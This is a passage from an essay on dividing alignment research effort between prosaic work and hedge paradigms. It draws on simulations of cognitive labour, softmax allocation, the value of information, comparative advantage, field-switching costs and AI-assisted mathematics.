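Kitcher and Strevens also assumed that scientists know how many people are working on each project and how much each additional person would help. Muldoon and Weisberg tested what happens without that knowledge in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011). They simulated 500 scientists who choose between two projects. The projects have the same maximum chance of success and the same reward, but the second is harder, meaning it needs more people to reach its potential. Each scientist in turn works out how much she would add to each project and joins the one with the larger expected reward. This repeats ten times so that the scientists can respond to one another's choices.

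The scientists sit at random points on a square grid, 35 units on a side, whose opposite edges join up. Distance on the grid represents how rarely two scientists communicate. With a radius of vision of about 24 units, everyone can see everyone else, and the scientists divide themselves well, with most taking the harder project. As the radius shrinks, more of them choose the easier one. At 12 units or less, a majority do, which Muldoon and Weisberg call a severe misallocation. Below 7 units, nobody works on the harder project.

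Each scientist can see about 185 of the 500 scientists at a radius of 12, and about 63 at a radius of 7. She acts as if the people she can see are the only ones. The easier project therefore looks understaffed to everyone, even when hundreds of scientists outside their view have joined it.

Real researchers know that they haven't met all their colleagues, and could estimate the size of each paradigm from the colleagues they do know. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that this would help much, because people mostly know others who do similar work, and because few scientists know how large their field is. The second reason matters less if returns are logarithmic, since a researcher comparing two paradigms then needs only the ratio of their sizes, which a representative sample would give her. If returns instead stop once a paradigm reaches a fixed size, she needs the actual numbers, and the published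 counts for prosaic alignment differ by a factor of about two.

The first reason applies fully to alignment. A researcher at an AI company may meet only prosaic alignment researchers day to day, while a theorist's friends may mostly be theorists. Each could then overestimate how crowded their own kind of work is.

Muldoon and Weisberg also let the scientists disagree about how easy the projects are, while keeping their average belief correct. This did less damage. With true easiness values of 0.02 and 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.02 in individual beliefs, about 7% of the scientists ended up on the wrong project, usually the easier one. When the easier project was twice as easy, nearly 12% did. In a community of only 50, too many scientists took the harder project instead.

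They conclude that the priority rule could make matters worse in real science. If poor information already sends too many people to the project most likely to succeed, a rule that favours that project even more might leave the others with no one. For alignment, the simulations suggest that a regularly updated public count of the researchers in each paradigm might do more to improve how they are divided than another argument about how tractable each paradigm is.

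### Whether seeking novelty helps

Someone who can't calculate marginal values might follow a simpler rule and avoid whatever others have already tried. Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009) seemed to show that this works extremely well. They represented a research topic as a grid of 10,201 patches. Each patch is one way of studying the topic, and its height is the significance of what a scientist would find there. The grid is flat except for two hills.

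Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. Controls ignore their colleagues and climb whenever they find higher ground. Followers prefer patches that others have visited, and mavericks prefer patches that nobody has. In groups of ten, the mavericks found both peaks 99% of the time, in 80 steps on average. The controls usually found both too but took thousands of steps, and the followers never did. Adding 10 mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of the hills that the group explored from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon suggested that the mavericks were helping followers who had got stuck. Since being a maverick probably takes more resources, they thought the ideal community would have a few mavericks among many followers.

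Six years later, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the computer code and found that two of the three strategies did not work as described. On flat ground, the controls stood still 98% of the time. The followers' code had "greater than or equal to" where it needed "greater than", so a follower with no one nearby kept stepping onto a new patch and then returning to the old one because she had already visited it. The table shows how groups of ten did before and after the corrections, with the average number of steps for groups that found both peaks.

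| Strategy | Found both peaks, original | Average steps | Found both peaks, corrected | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

With the corrected code, mavericks lose their advantage over people who ignore their colleagues. Mavericks still explore more of the hills than followers do, but Alexander and colleagues found that they don't help the followers. A group of 100 followers explored 23% of the hills on their own and 21% after 50 mavericks joined them, so everything the mixed group gained came from the mavericks' own exploring.

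Alexander and colleagues then tried more rugged landscapes, in which the value of one belief or technique depends on which others a scientist combines it with. Copying a colleague's successful change helped the group when the landscape was smooth and regular, but made no difference when these dependencies were random. They concluded that there is no general answer to whether scientists should copy each other, because nobody knows the shape of a real research landscape in advance.

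Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes the original results partly to implausible modelling choices and offers another landscape model. In that model, a mixture of explorers and followers does better, though with a restriction.

None of this counts against marginal allocation, because a maverick goes to an untried patch without estimating what one more person would add there. But the corrected simulations do weaken the idea that funders should support unconventional alignment research because contrarians make everyone else more productive.

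### Softmax and argmax

Leech and Kulveit propose a different rule for communities that can't calculate the best division. They think effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their time and money, too often estimate the value of each option and then put everything into the one with the highest estimate. Mathematicians call this argmax. It suits a single donor with reliable estimates, but when a whole community does it, the top option runs short of supervisors, nobody explores new options, and a small change in the estimates can send people from one cause to another. Leech and Kulveit have seen individuals lose years of work to such switches.

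Their alternative is softmax, which gives every option a share. If option i has estimated value vᵢ, its share is

e^(vᵢ/T) ÷ (e^(v₁/T) + e^(v₂/T) + …),

where T is called the temperature. Suppose a community values prosaic alignment at 10, a hedge at 8 and agent foundations at 6.

| Temperature | Prosaic alignment | Hedge | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
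| 5 | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| 100 | 34% | 33% | 33% |

Softmax gives the same answer as argmax at a very low temperature and treats all the options alike at a very high one. Leech and Kulveit think a community should start with a high temperature while it knows little, then lower the temperature as it learns from the results. Some people should therefore work on the second-best and third-best options even if everybody agrees on the ranking, and they needn't persuade themselves that their option is the best.

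They concede that argmax could achieve all this in theory, if a community used it to choose how to divide its people among the options, instead of to choose a single option, and took account of diminishing returns, individual skills and the supply of supervisors. The best division would usually spread people out, as the equal-slope condition does. They call this method "enlightened argmax" and doubt that people can compute it. In practice, they say, most people take the top recommendation from a central source such as 80,000 Hours and adjust it slightly to suit themselves.

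A commenter replied that working better than the naive version in some respects is a weak justification, and asked for a proof that softmax is at least approximately optimal, which the essay doesn't give. Softmax also has the awkward property that a project's share depends on how it is listed. At a temperature of 5, listing the hedge as two projects of the same value raises its combined share from 32% to 48%, though the research is unchanged.

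Softmax gives exactly the right answer in one case. If each paradigm's value is ln(pᵢtᵢ), the logarithm of its probability times its tractability, its softmax share is proportional to (pᵢtᵢ)^(1/T). This is the best division for isoelastic returns when the temperature T equals η, the number that sets how fast returns diminish. A temperature of 1 gives proportional allocation, and a temperature of ½ gives the 988 to 12 split that is best when value grows with the square root of the number of researchers.

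But this supports a different use of temperature from the one Leech and Kulveit recommend. They would lower it towards zero as the community learns more, until everyone works on the best option. If returns diminish, the community should stay spread out even when it has nothing left to learn. A single temperature can't represent both uncertainty, which is a reason to explore, and diminishing returns, which are a reason to divide people between options.

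### Funding a hedge for what it reveals

A better case for exploring comes from the value of information, which is how much a decision improves when the decision-maker learns something first. Suppose each prosaic researcher produces 1 unit of value, and the hedge has a 20% chance of being tractable. A hedge researcher would produce 3 units if it is tractable and nothing otherwise, for an expected output of 0.6. A funder who had to assign 100 researchers permanently would therefore put them all on prosaic alignment and expect 100 units.

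Now suppose that five researchers could find out whether the hedge is tractable, and that the other 95 could then move. If it is tractable, all 100 work on the hedge and produce 300 units. If it isn't, the 95 produce 95 units and the five produce nothing. The expected total is 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 95 = 136 units. The trial is well worth running, although each of the five has an 80% chance of producing only a negative result.

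The trial's value depends on how many people will act on it. It reduces expected output by 2 units and adds 0.4 units for each researcher who would switch if it succeeded, so it breaks even at five researchers. A large funder can move many people and may find such a trial worthwhile even if nobody else acts on it. A small donor who pays for it depends on others reading the results and changing their plans, which they may not do if they work for companies that have no use for the hedge.

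The example assumes that failure shows the hedge is intractable. After two years without progress, the five might have been trying the wrong ideas on a tractable problem, or good ideas on a very hard one. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies this ambiguity. One of its examples is a computer scientist who does not know which architecture would produce artificial general intelligence or how large the system would have to be.

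In Wu's model, a researcher divides her effort among the approaches she has thought of, and can pay a fixed cost to think of another. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and she can't tell which. A valid approach leads to a breakthrough after a random time, which is shorter on average if the problem is easy. If she knows how hard the problem is, she should work on each approach for a fixed amount of time, then drop it for good and try a new one.

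A researcher who doesn't know how hard the problem is should sometimes return to an earlier approach. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. After she works on her first approach for 1.06 units of time without success, she should put the chance that the problem is hard at 60% and the chance that her approach is valid at 41%. She then works on a second approach for the same time, also without success. The chance that the problem is hard rises to 69%, and the chance that her first approach is valid rises slightly, to 43%, because the problem's difficulty now explains more of that approach's failure. She therefore divides her time between both approaches for a while before she starts a third.

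The standard tool for such decisions is the Gittins index, which gives each project a score. Working on the project with the highest score is optimal when the projects are independent, but in Wu's model each failure gives information about every other approach, so the index no longer applies.

Whether she should ever stop looking for new approaches depends on what "hard" means. If it means merely slow to solve, she should never stop, Wu finds. Once she has tried all her present approaches for long enough, she concludes that they were probably all flawed, so their failure isn't evidence of how hard the problem is. If "hard" means impossible, she should pay for only a limited number of approaches. People who disagree about whether alignment might be impossible could therefore reasonably disagree, after the same run of failures, about whether to fund another attempt.

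The model fits some alignment choices better than others because any valid approach in it solves the problem. That could be true of agent foundations and prosaic methods that aim to make the same deep learning system safe, but not of a hedge against brain-like AI, since success there would do little for a language model. Wu's researcher can also return to an old approach without penalty, while an alignment funder who closes a programme loses its people to other jobs. If the programme might be worth reviving, the funder could pay someone to record what its researchers tried, or keep one or two of them who could restart it.

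Wu also considers an investor who pays an entrepreneur to search. Both want a breakthrough as soon as possible, but the entrepreneur receives only a share of its value, and she stays with each approach longer than the investor would like. Wu finds that the investor can have reason to offer her a larger share of an early success, because new approaches tried early remain available later. As failures accumulate and both become more pessimistic, the investor may have to raise the share again to keep her exploring, and the best contract sometimes tolerates or even rewards early failure. Grants for alignment research rarely include a share of a breakthrough's value, but a funder could get a similar effect by promising to renew a hedge's grant if its researchers abandon their first idea for good reasons.

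## How a researcher's comparative advantage changes the answer

The earlier calculations mostly treat researchers as interchangeable. But a gifted experimenter who knows little neuroscience, for example, needs to know whether her own strengths outweigh a shortage of people in other paradigms.

### The rule for one person

Let x be what she would produce in a year of prosaic work and y what she would produce in a year on hedges, each measured against a typical researcher's output in that field. Let Vp be the value of one more unit of prosaic output and Vh the value of one more unit of hedge output. She does more good on hedges if y × Vh is greater than x × Vp, which means

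y ÷ x > Vp ÷ Vh.

Only the left side depends on the researcher. In the invented community, with 970 people on prosaic alignment and 30 on hedges, hedge output is worth 3.6 times as much as prosaic output, so the right side is 1/3.6. Anyone who would be at least 28% as productive on hedges as in prosaic work should move. This threshold rises as more people move to hedges. The table assumes that each person who moves does as well as a typical hedge researcher.

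| People who have moved | Value of hedge output ÷ prosaic output | Bar for the next person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 28% |
| 20 | 2.1 | 47% |
| 40 | 1.5 | 68% |
| 70 | 1.0 | 100% |

Comparative advantage is a comparison with other people, but their skills aren't a separate term in the rule because they already affect the two values. If twenty excellent neuroscientists join the hedge, another unit of hedge output becomes less valuable, and she needs a better reason to join them.

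Now suppose there are only two researchers, A and B. A can produce 10 units of prosaic work or 6 units of hedge work, and B can produce 2 units of either. A unit of hedge work is worth 1.5 units of prosaic work.

| Who works on the hedge | Prosaic output | Hedge output | Total value in prosaic units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 13 |
| A | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Both | 0 | 8 | 12 |

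B should move and A should stay, although B is worse at both kinds of work. A would give up 10 units to produce hedge work worth 9, while B would give up 2 to produce hedge work worth 3. A manager who moved only A, the better hedge researcher, would get the worst of the four results. How many people should move depends on the marginal value of hedge work. If it were worth less than 1 unit, both should stay, and if it were worth more than about 1.67, both should move. In between, only B should move, because B has the comparative advantage in hedge work.

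Comparative advantage is the right guide while the hedge has room for everyone whose move would add value, but when places are scarce, absolute ability matters too. Suppose hedge work is worth 3.6 units, so both A and B should move, but the hedge's only supervisor can take just one of them. Sending A adds 6 × 3.6 − 10 = 11.6 units and sending B adds 2 × 3.6 − 2 = 5.2, so A should get the place.

Skill can also affect how many people should move. If all 970 prosaic researchers would be half as productive on hedges, 43 should move instead of 70, and if they would be a quarter as productive, nobody should. But if their abilities on hedges are spread evenly, from useless to as good as a typical hedge researcher, about 66 should move, because such a large group includes many people who would do well. The best-suited 66 would add as much as 64 typical hedge researchers, about twice as much as 66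 people chosen at random.

### How much people differ

One participant in an online discussion of safety careers believed that a handful of people would have most of the impact. The participant thought that whether someone could become one of them might matter more to her choice than the field's scale or neglectedness. The analysis under discussion had advised newcomers who know nothing about their own ability to expect the average contribution, which in a field like this is much higher than the median. For example, if ninety researchers produce 1 unit each and ten produce 41 each, the average is 5 and the median is 1.

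A 41-fold difference between people would easily outweigh a 3.6-fold difference between fields, but only if it is specific to one kind of work. Someone who is 41 times as productive as most colleagues because she is clever and works hard would probably be outstanding in either field, so her ratio of y to x would be close to 1. Like anyone else with that ratio, she should then go where one more unit is worth most, though her choice matters more because she produces more.

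Muldoon's *Diversity, rationality, and the division of cognitive labor* (2017) reverses the usual model, in which scientists such as Kitcher's chemists have a problem and choose a method. Muldoon assumes that scientists have fixed skills and look for problems to use them on, which he argues better explains why they increasingly cooperate and how they move between fields. A researcher who thinks this way would start by asking which alignment problems need what she can already do, and she might never compare whole paradigms.

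The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit, seems to have started this way. Its founders include cryptographers, who are used to turning a vague idea such as secrecy into a precise definition and then inventing mechanisms that satisfy it. They want to do the same for AI safety, with explicit assumptions and guarantees that people can analyse before they deploy a system. Suppose a cryptographer would be 90% as productive as a typical theorist there but only 30% as productive as a typical interpretability researcher. She should choose theory even if a typical researcher's marginal value is higher in interpretability, as long as it is less than three times as high.

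### What it costs to change field

Most researchers have already specialised. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill et al., 2025) found that the further scientists move from their previous work, the less impact their new work has. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praised the data but said the research had neglected the benefits of pivoting. It also suggested other possible explanations for the finding, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals want.

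Citations, the usual measure of impact, have a further problem when a researcher moves to a hedge. In a field of five people, few others can cite a paper, even if it is exactly what the field needs. So the penalty is good evidence that a newcomer will start at a disadvantage, but it probably exaggerates how much less her work will be worth.

Scientists also seem reluctant to change topics. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for work on particular topics. They were much more likely to apply if the topic resembled what they already did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times as large an effect as being at the 80th percentile. More money also made researchers more likely to apply,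 but its effect was much smaller than that of similarity.

In the abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers reported that getting a scientist to make a small change in direction, of one standard deviation, took four times the funding, or about $1 million more a year. If an alignment funder had to pay four times as much for each researcher who moved to a hedge, the 3.6-fold advantage per person would shrink to about 0.9 per dollar. Myers studied established biomedical scientists, so a young alignment researcher might be much cheaper to persuade. Myers also found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, enough to more than offset the extra cost.

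The individual can add retraining to her own calculation. If she has T useful years left and will produce nothing for the first s of them, the bar becomes

(Vp ÷ Vh) × T ÷ (T − s).

With the original ratio of 3.6 and two years of retraining, it looks like this:

| Useful years left | Bar for moving to the hedge |
|---|---|
| 13 | 33% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 2 or fewer | She should not move |

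Forecasters disagree about which row applies. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) gives Ege Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040, which would leave about 13 years. In the same debate, Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, so on his forecast two years of retraining would never be worthwhile. Both forecasts leave room for a much shorter move. If she needs only three months to catch up, the bar is just 30% even with three years left. A researcher with short timelines can therefore take neglect seriously if she looks for neglected problems close to her present work.

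### Training newcomers instead of moving people

Philosophers who model the division of scientific labour often assume that switching methods takes a scientist no time or effort. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, calls this the Painless Transferability Assumption and rejects it. Even a chemist who is good at both of Kitcher's methods would need perhaps a few weeks to prepare her laboratory and catch up on the literature, and learning a new kind of experiment can take months. Viola thinks researchers switch methods less readily than Kitcher's model assumes, and that some may not switch at all.

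Since every scientist has to be trained once anyway, Viola concludes that a community should get the division it wants through doctoral programmes and hiring, and ask as few people as possible to switch later. This is feasible in a growing field. If the community of 1,000 grew by 21% a year, the rate estimated for technical AI safety, it would gain 210 people in the first year. If 91 of them went to work on hedges, the community would reach its 10% target of 121 people. If the change were spread over three years, hedges would need only 19% of the newcomers, and nobody would have to leave prosaic alignment.

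But 30 hedge researchers may not be able to train even that many. A newcomer to prosaic alignment can join a programme such as MATS for ten weeks, run experiments on existing models, and find out fairly soon whether the experiments worked. Kidd estimates that people who connect theory to experiments need a year or two.

Experienced theorists are now gathering in one place, but mostly to do research. Resolution is a nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. It plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, but does not currently plan to take on people who need a lot of mentoring. Its founders worry that Resolution may reduce opportunities for those people, because it will recruit from the small group of senior researchers who might otherwise start organisations or supervise.

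Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* names five members, who will continue research in the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The team will hire experienced people first, then interns and junior researchers. A student drawn to this work may therefore do well to learn the mathematics while waiting for a supervisor.

Money is not the main obstacle here. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. A funder who can't yet spend part of a grant for lack of people has a reason to pay experienced theorists to teach.

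Whoever hires now will also influence who gets hired later. Viola points out that a Copernican professor is very unlikely to choose a Ptolemaic candidate. A university or company that hires only prosaic researchers this year will probably have prosaic researchers judging applicants in ten years, even if the probabilities have changed by then.

### Whether neglect should guide a career

Some people who use neglectedness to compare charities doubt that it works for careers. Participants in one online discussion agreed that it helps identify projects that only need more funding, but that people who use it to choose a career will systematically miss high-leverage positions. For example, a researcher who joins a large AI company's safety team works in a crowded field but might influence how the company trains its next model.

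There is a good reason to treat money and careers differently. A dollar is equally useful to every field that can spend it, and a funder can look for someone with the right skills, but a researcher has to rely on her own. For her, neglect affects only one side of the inequality, and her ratio of y to x could be anywhere from nearly zero to well above 1. The objection is weaker against marginal allocation, because a calculation that includes her output and influence already accounts for leverage.

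Others think that working where one is unusual is itself a contribution. This is easiest to defend when somebody else would have filled the ordinary job. Suppose a researcher could produce 10 units of work in a prosaic alignment post. If she turns it down, the runner-up will take it and produce 8. If she accepts, the runner-up will produce 3 somewhere else, so she adds 10 − 8 + 3 = 5 units. Now suppose a post working on a hedge would stay empty without her, and her work there would be worth 6 units of prosaic work. She should take that post, even though she would produce more in the prosaic one.

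The argument fails if the runner-up would do nearly as well elsewhere. If the runner-up could produce 7 units there instead of 3, taking the prosaic post would add 9. If experienced alignment researchers are as scarce as Resolution claims, some posts would stay empty whatever the field, though people often assume that employers have many applicants of nearly equal quality.

Being unusual also helps a researcher only if it changes what she can do. A neuroscientist who joins brain-like AI safety may notice things that programmers miss. A programmer who does so because few others have becomes unusual too, but the move gives her no more insight into the brain.

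### Judging one's own fit

Most people have never tried both kinds of work long enough to know x and y, so they guess from what they enjoy or what others admire. Enjoyment is somewhat informative. Gillen thinks agent foundations needs researchers who are curious about the subject for its own sake, because without that curiosity they easily drift away from the confusions they should resolve. Someone who finds those questions dull probably won't keep working on them for ten years. But plenty of people enjoy thinking about the nature of agency without making any progress, and theoretical work gives them few signs of this.

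A researcher's status among her colleagues can lead her to underrate or overrate her ability. The third-best experimenter on an excellent team may conclude that she is bad at experiments when she is far better than most people in the field. In a hedge with four colleagues, she might seem brilliant because nobody else can judge her work. In the two-person example, B could easily see A do three times as much hedge work and decide against working on the hedge, although that is where she adds more.

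How much a researcher's contribution suffers when she misjudges her productivity depends on which side of the bar she is really on. Suppose she would be 20% as productive on hedges but thinks it is 40%, so she moves. With hedge output worth 3.6 times as much, she contributes 72% of what she would have in prosaic work. Now suppose she would be 50% as productive but thinks it is 25%, so she stays. She contributes only 56% of what she could have on the hedge. While the imbalance is this large, an interested researcher who suspects she might be near the bar has a reason to try the hedge. As more people move and the bar rises, the same overestimate reduces her contribution by more.

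She can improve her guess by doing a small project in each field, perhaps three months long, and asking people in that field how the results compare with what they would expect from a newcomer. This is less reliable for theory, since even a good theorist may produce nothing in three months. An experienced researcher might still be able to tell whether she discards bad ideas for good reasons.

### When AI systems do part of the research

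AI systems now do research too, and are better at some parts of it than others. Suppose AI makes every researcher in one field g times as productive. With logarithmic returns, this doesn't change where the next person should go, because the field's value becomes ln(gn) = ln g + ln n, whose slope is still 1/n. On the wider family of curves, the speedup multiplies the next researcher's value by g^(1−η). If AI quadrupled theorists' output and left everyone else's alone, the next theorist would be worth twice as much at an η of ½ and only a quarter as much at an η of 2. A speedup in theory is therefore a reason to become a theorist only if the field has a good supply of further problems, so that η is below 1.

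This assumes that AI multiplies what people do, but it could instead replace them. If AI does the work of 100 theorists alongside 30 human ones, and their work is interchangeable, the slope falls from 1/30 to 1/130. The next human theorist then adds less than a quarter of what she would have added without the AI.

Recent mathematics gives some evidence for both possibilities. Kearns and Roth (2026) report in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* that AI tools can write rigorous proofs from a high-level sketch. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. At 17 million lines of code (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*), the formal proof is longer than any human theorist could have written.

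Alignment theorists have started to use these abilities. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how one Resolution researcher and a group of AI agents formalised the resolution of singularities, a theorem in geometry that the organisation needs for its theory of how networks learn. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced 600,000 lines of computer-checked proof. Resolution expects theory to make more automation possible, because researchers who alternate between theory and experiments have two ways to screen out false progress. However, the researcher and the agents first wrote a 112-page plan that closely followed existing publications, and agent foundations has no such literature for many of its main questions. Gillen, whose team joined Resolution partly to use AI, isn't sure how much it will help.

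In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) reports being about 50% more productive overall with AI, even though it can do in minutes some things that used to take hours. Other parts of a mathematician's work, such as coming up with theorems and making an argument clear, still take time. Removing a third of the work and leaving the rest unchanged would produce a 50% gain.

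Automating part of the work can change who has the advantage, even if nobody learns anything new. Suppose one theorist needs four months to find the right definitions and eight to prove the theorem, while another needs eight months for the definitions and four for the proof. Each produces one result a year. If AI makes the proofs almost instant, the first produces three results a year and the second produces one and a half. A student who had planned to enter theory because she is unusually good at long proofs should reconsider, while one who is good at seeing what to define has a stronger case for entering theory than before.

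Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. Bessis (2026) gives an example in *The fall of the theorem economy*, where he says the proof of his second-best theorem takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) say the mathematician's role will shift towards judgement, vision and understanding. In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, Campante (2026) argues that people can't use knowledge they don't understand, so experts who can work out what an AI has done may become more valuable.

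*Mathematics Without Mathematicians* predicts that AI will overtake people in taste as well. On this view, a human who chooses the problems will eventually get worse results than one who gives the AI a proof checker and leaves it alone. The examples above don't rule this out, since they describe what models lack now. But a proof checker can't determine whether a definition of agency describes anything a real AI system does. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) develops the worry about automation in detail, and Resolution, which cites it, expects that some mistakes will be very hard to catch wherever research relies on taste.

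Prosaic work may gain as much from AI as theory does. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, suggests that a model able to work through 175,000 files of proof might also work through the billions of features that interpretability researchers want to understand. A commenter replied that this helps only if robust alignment exists, and suspected that finding it is far harder than the Riemann hypothesis. Prosaic researchers also have an advantage because AI tools have more existing work to draw on in their area. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports that James Evans and colleagues studied 41 million research papers and found that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. If that holds in alignment, AI will make people more productive where many already work, and researchers who can make progress without much precedent will be rarer in the approaches pursued as a hedge.

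Even an AI better than people at every task would still leave them useful work at first. B adds value in the two-person example because A can't do both jobs at once. The computing power that researchers can afford still limits AI labour, and the week of formalisation cost more than many of them earn in a year. Unlike A, though, an AI system can be copied. If running another copy became cheap enough, B would add almost nothing in either field, so a researcher who expects that soon should be reluctant to spend two of her remaining years retraining.
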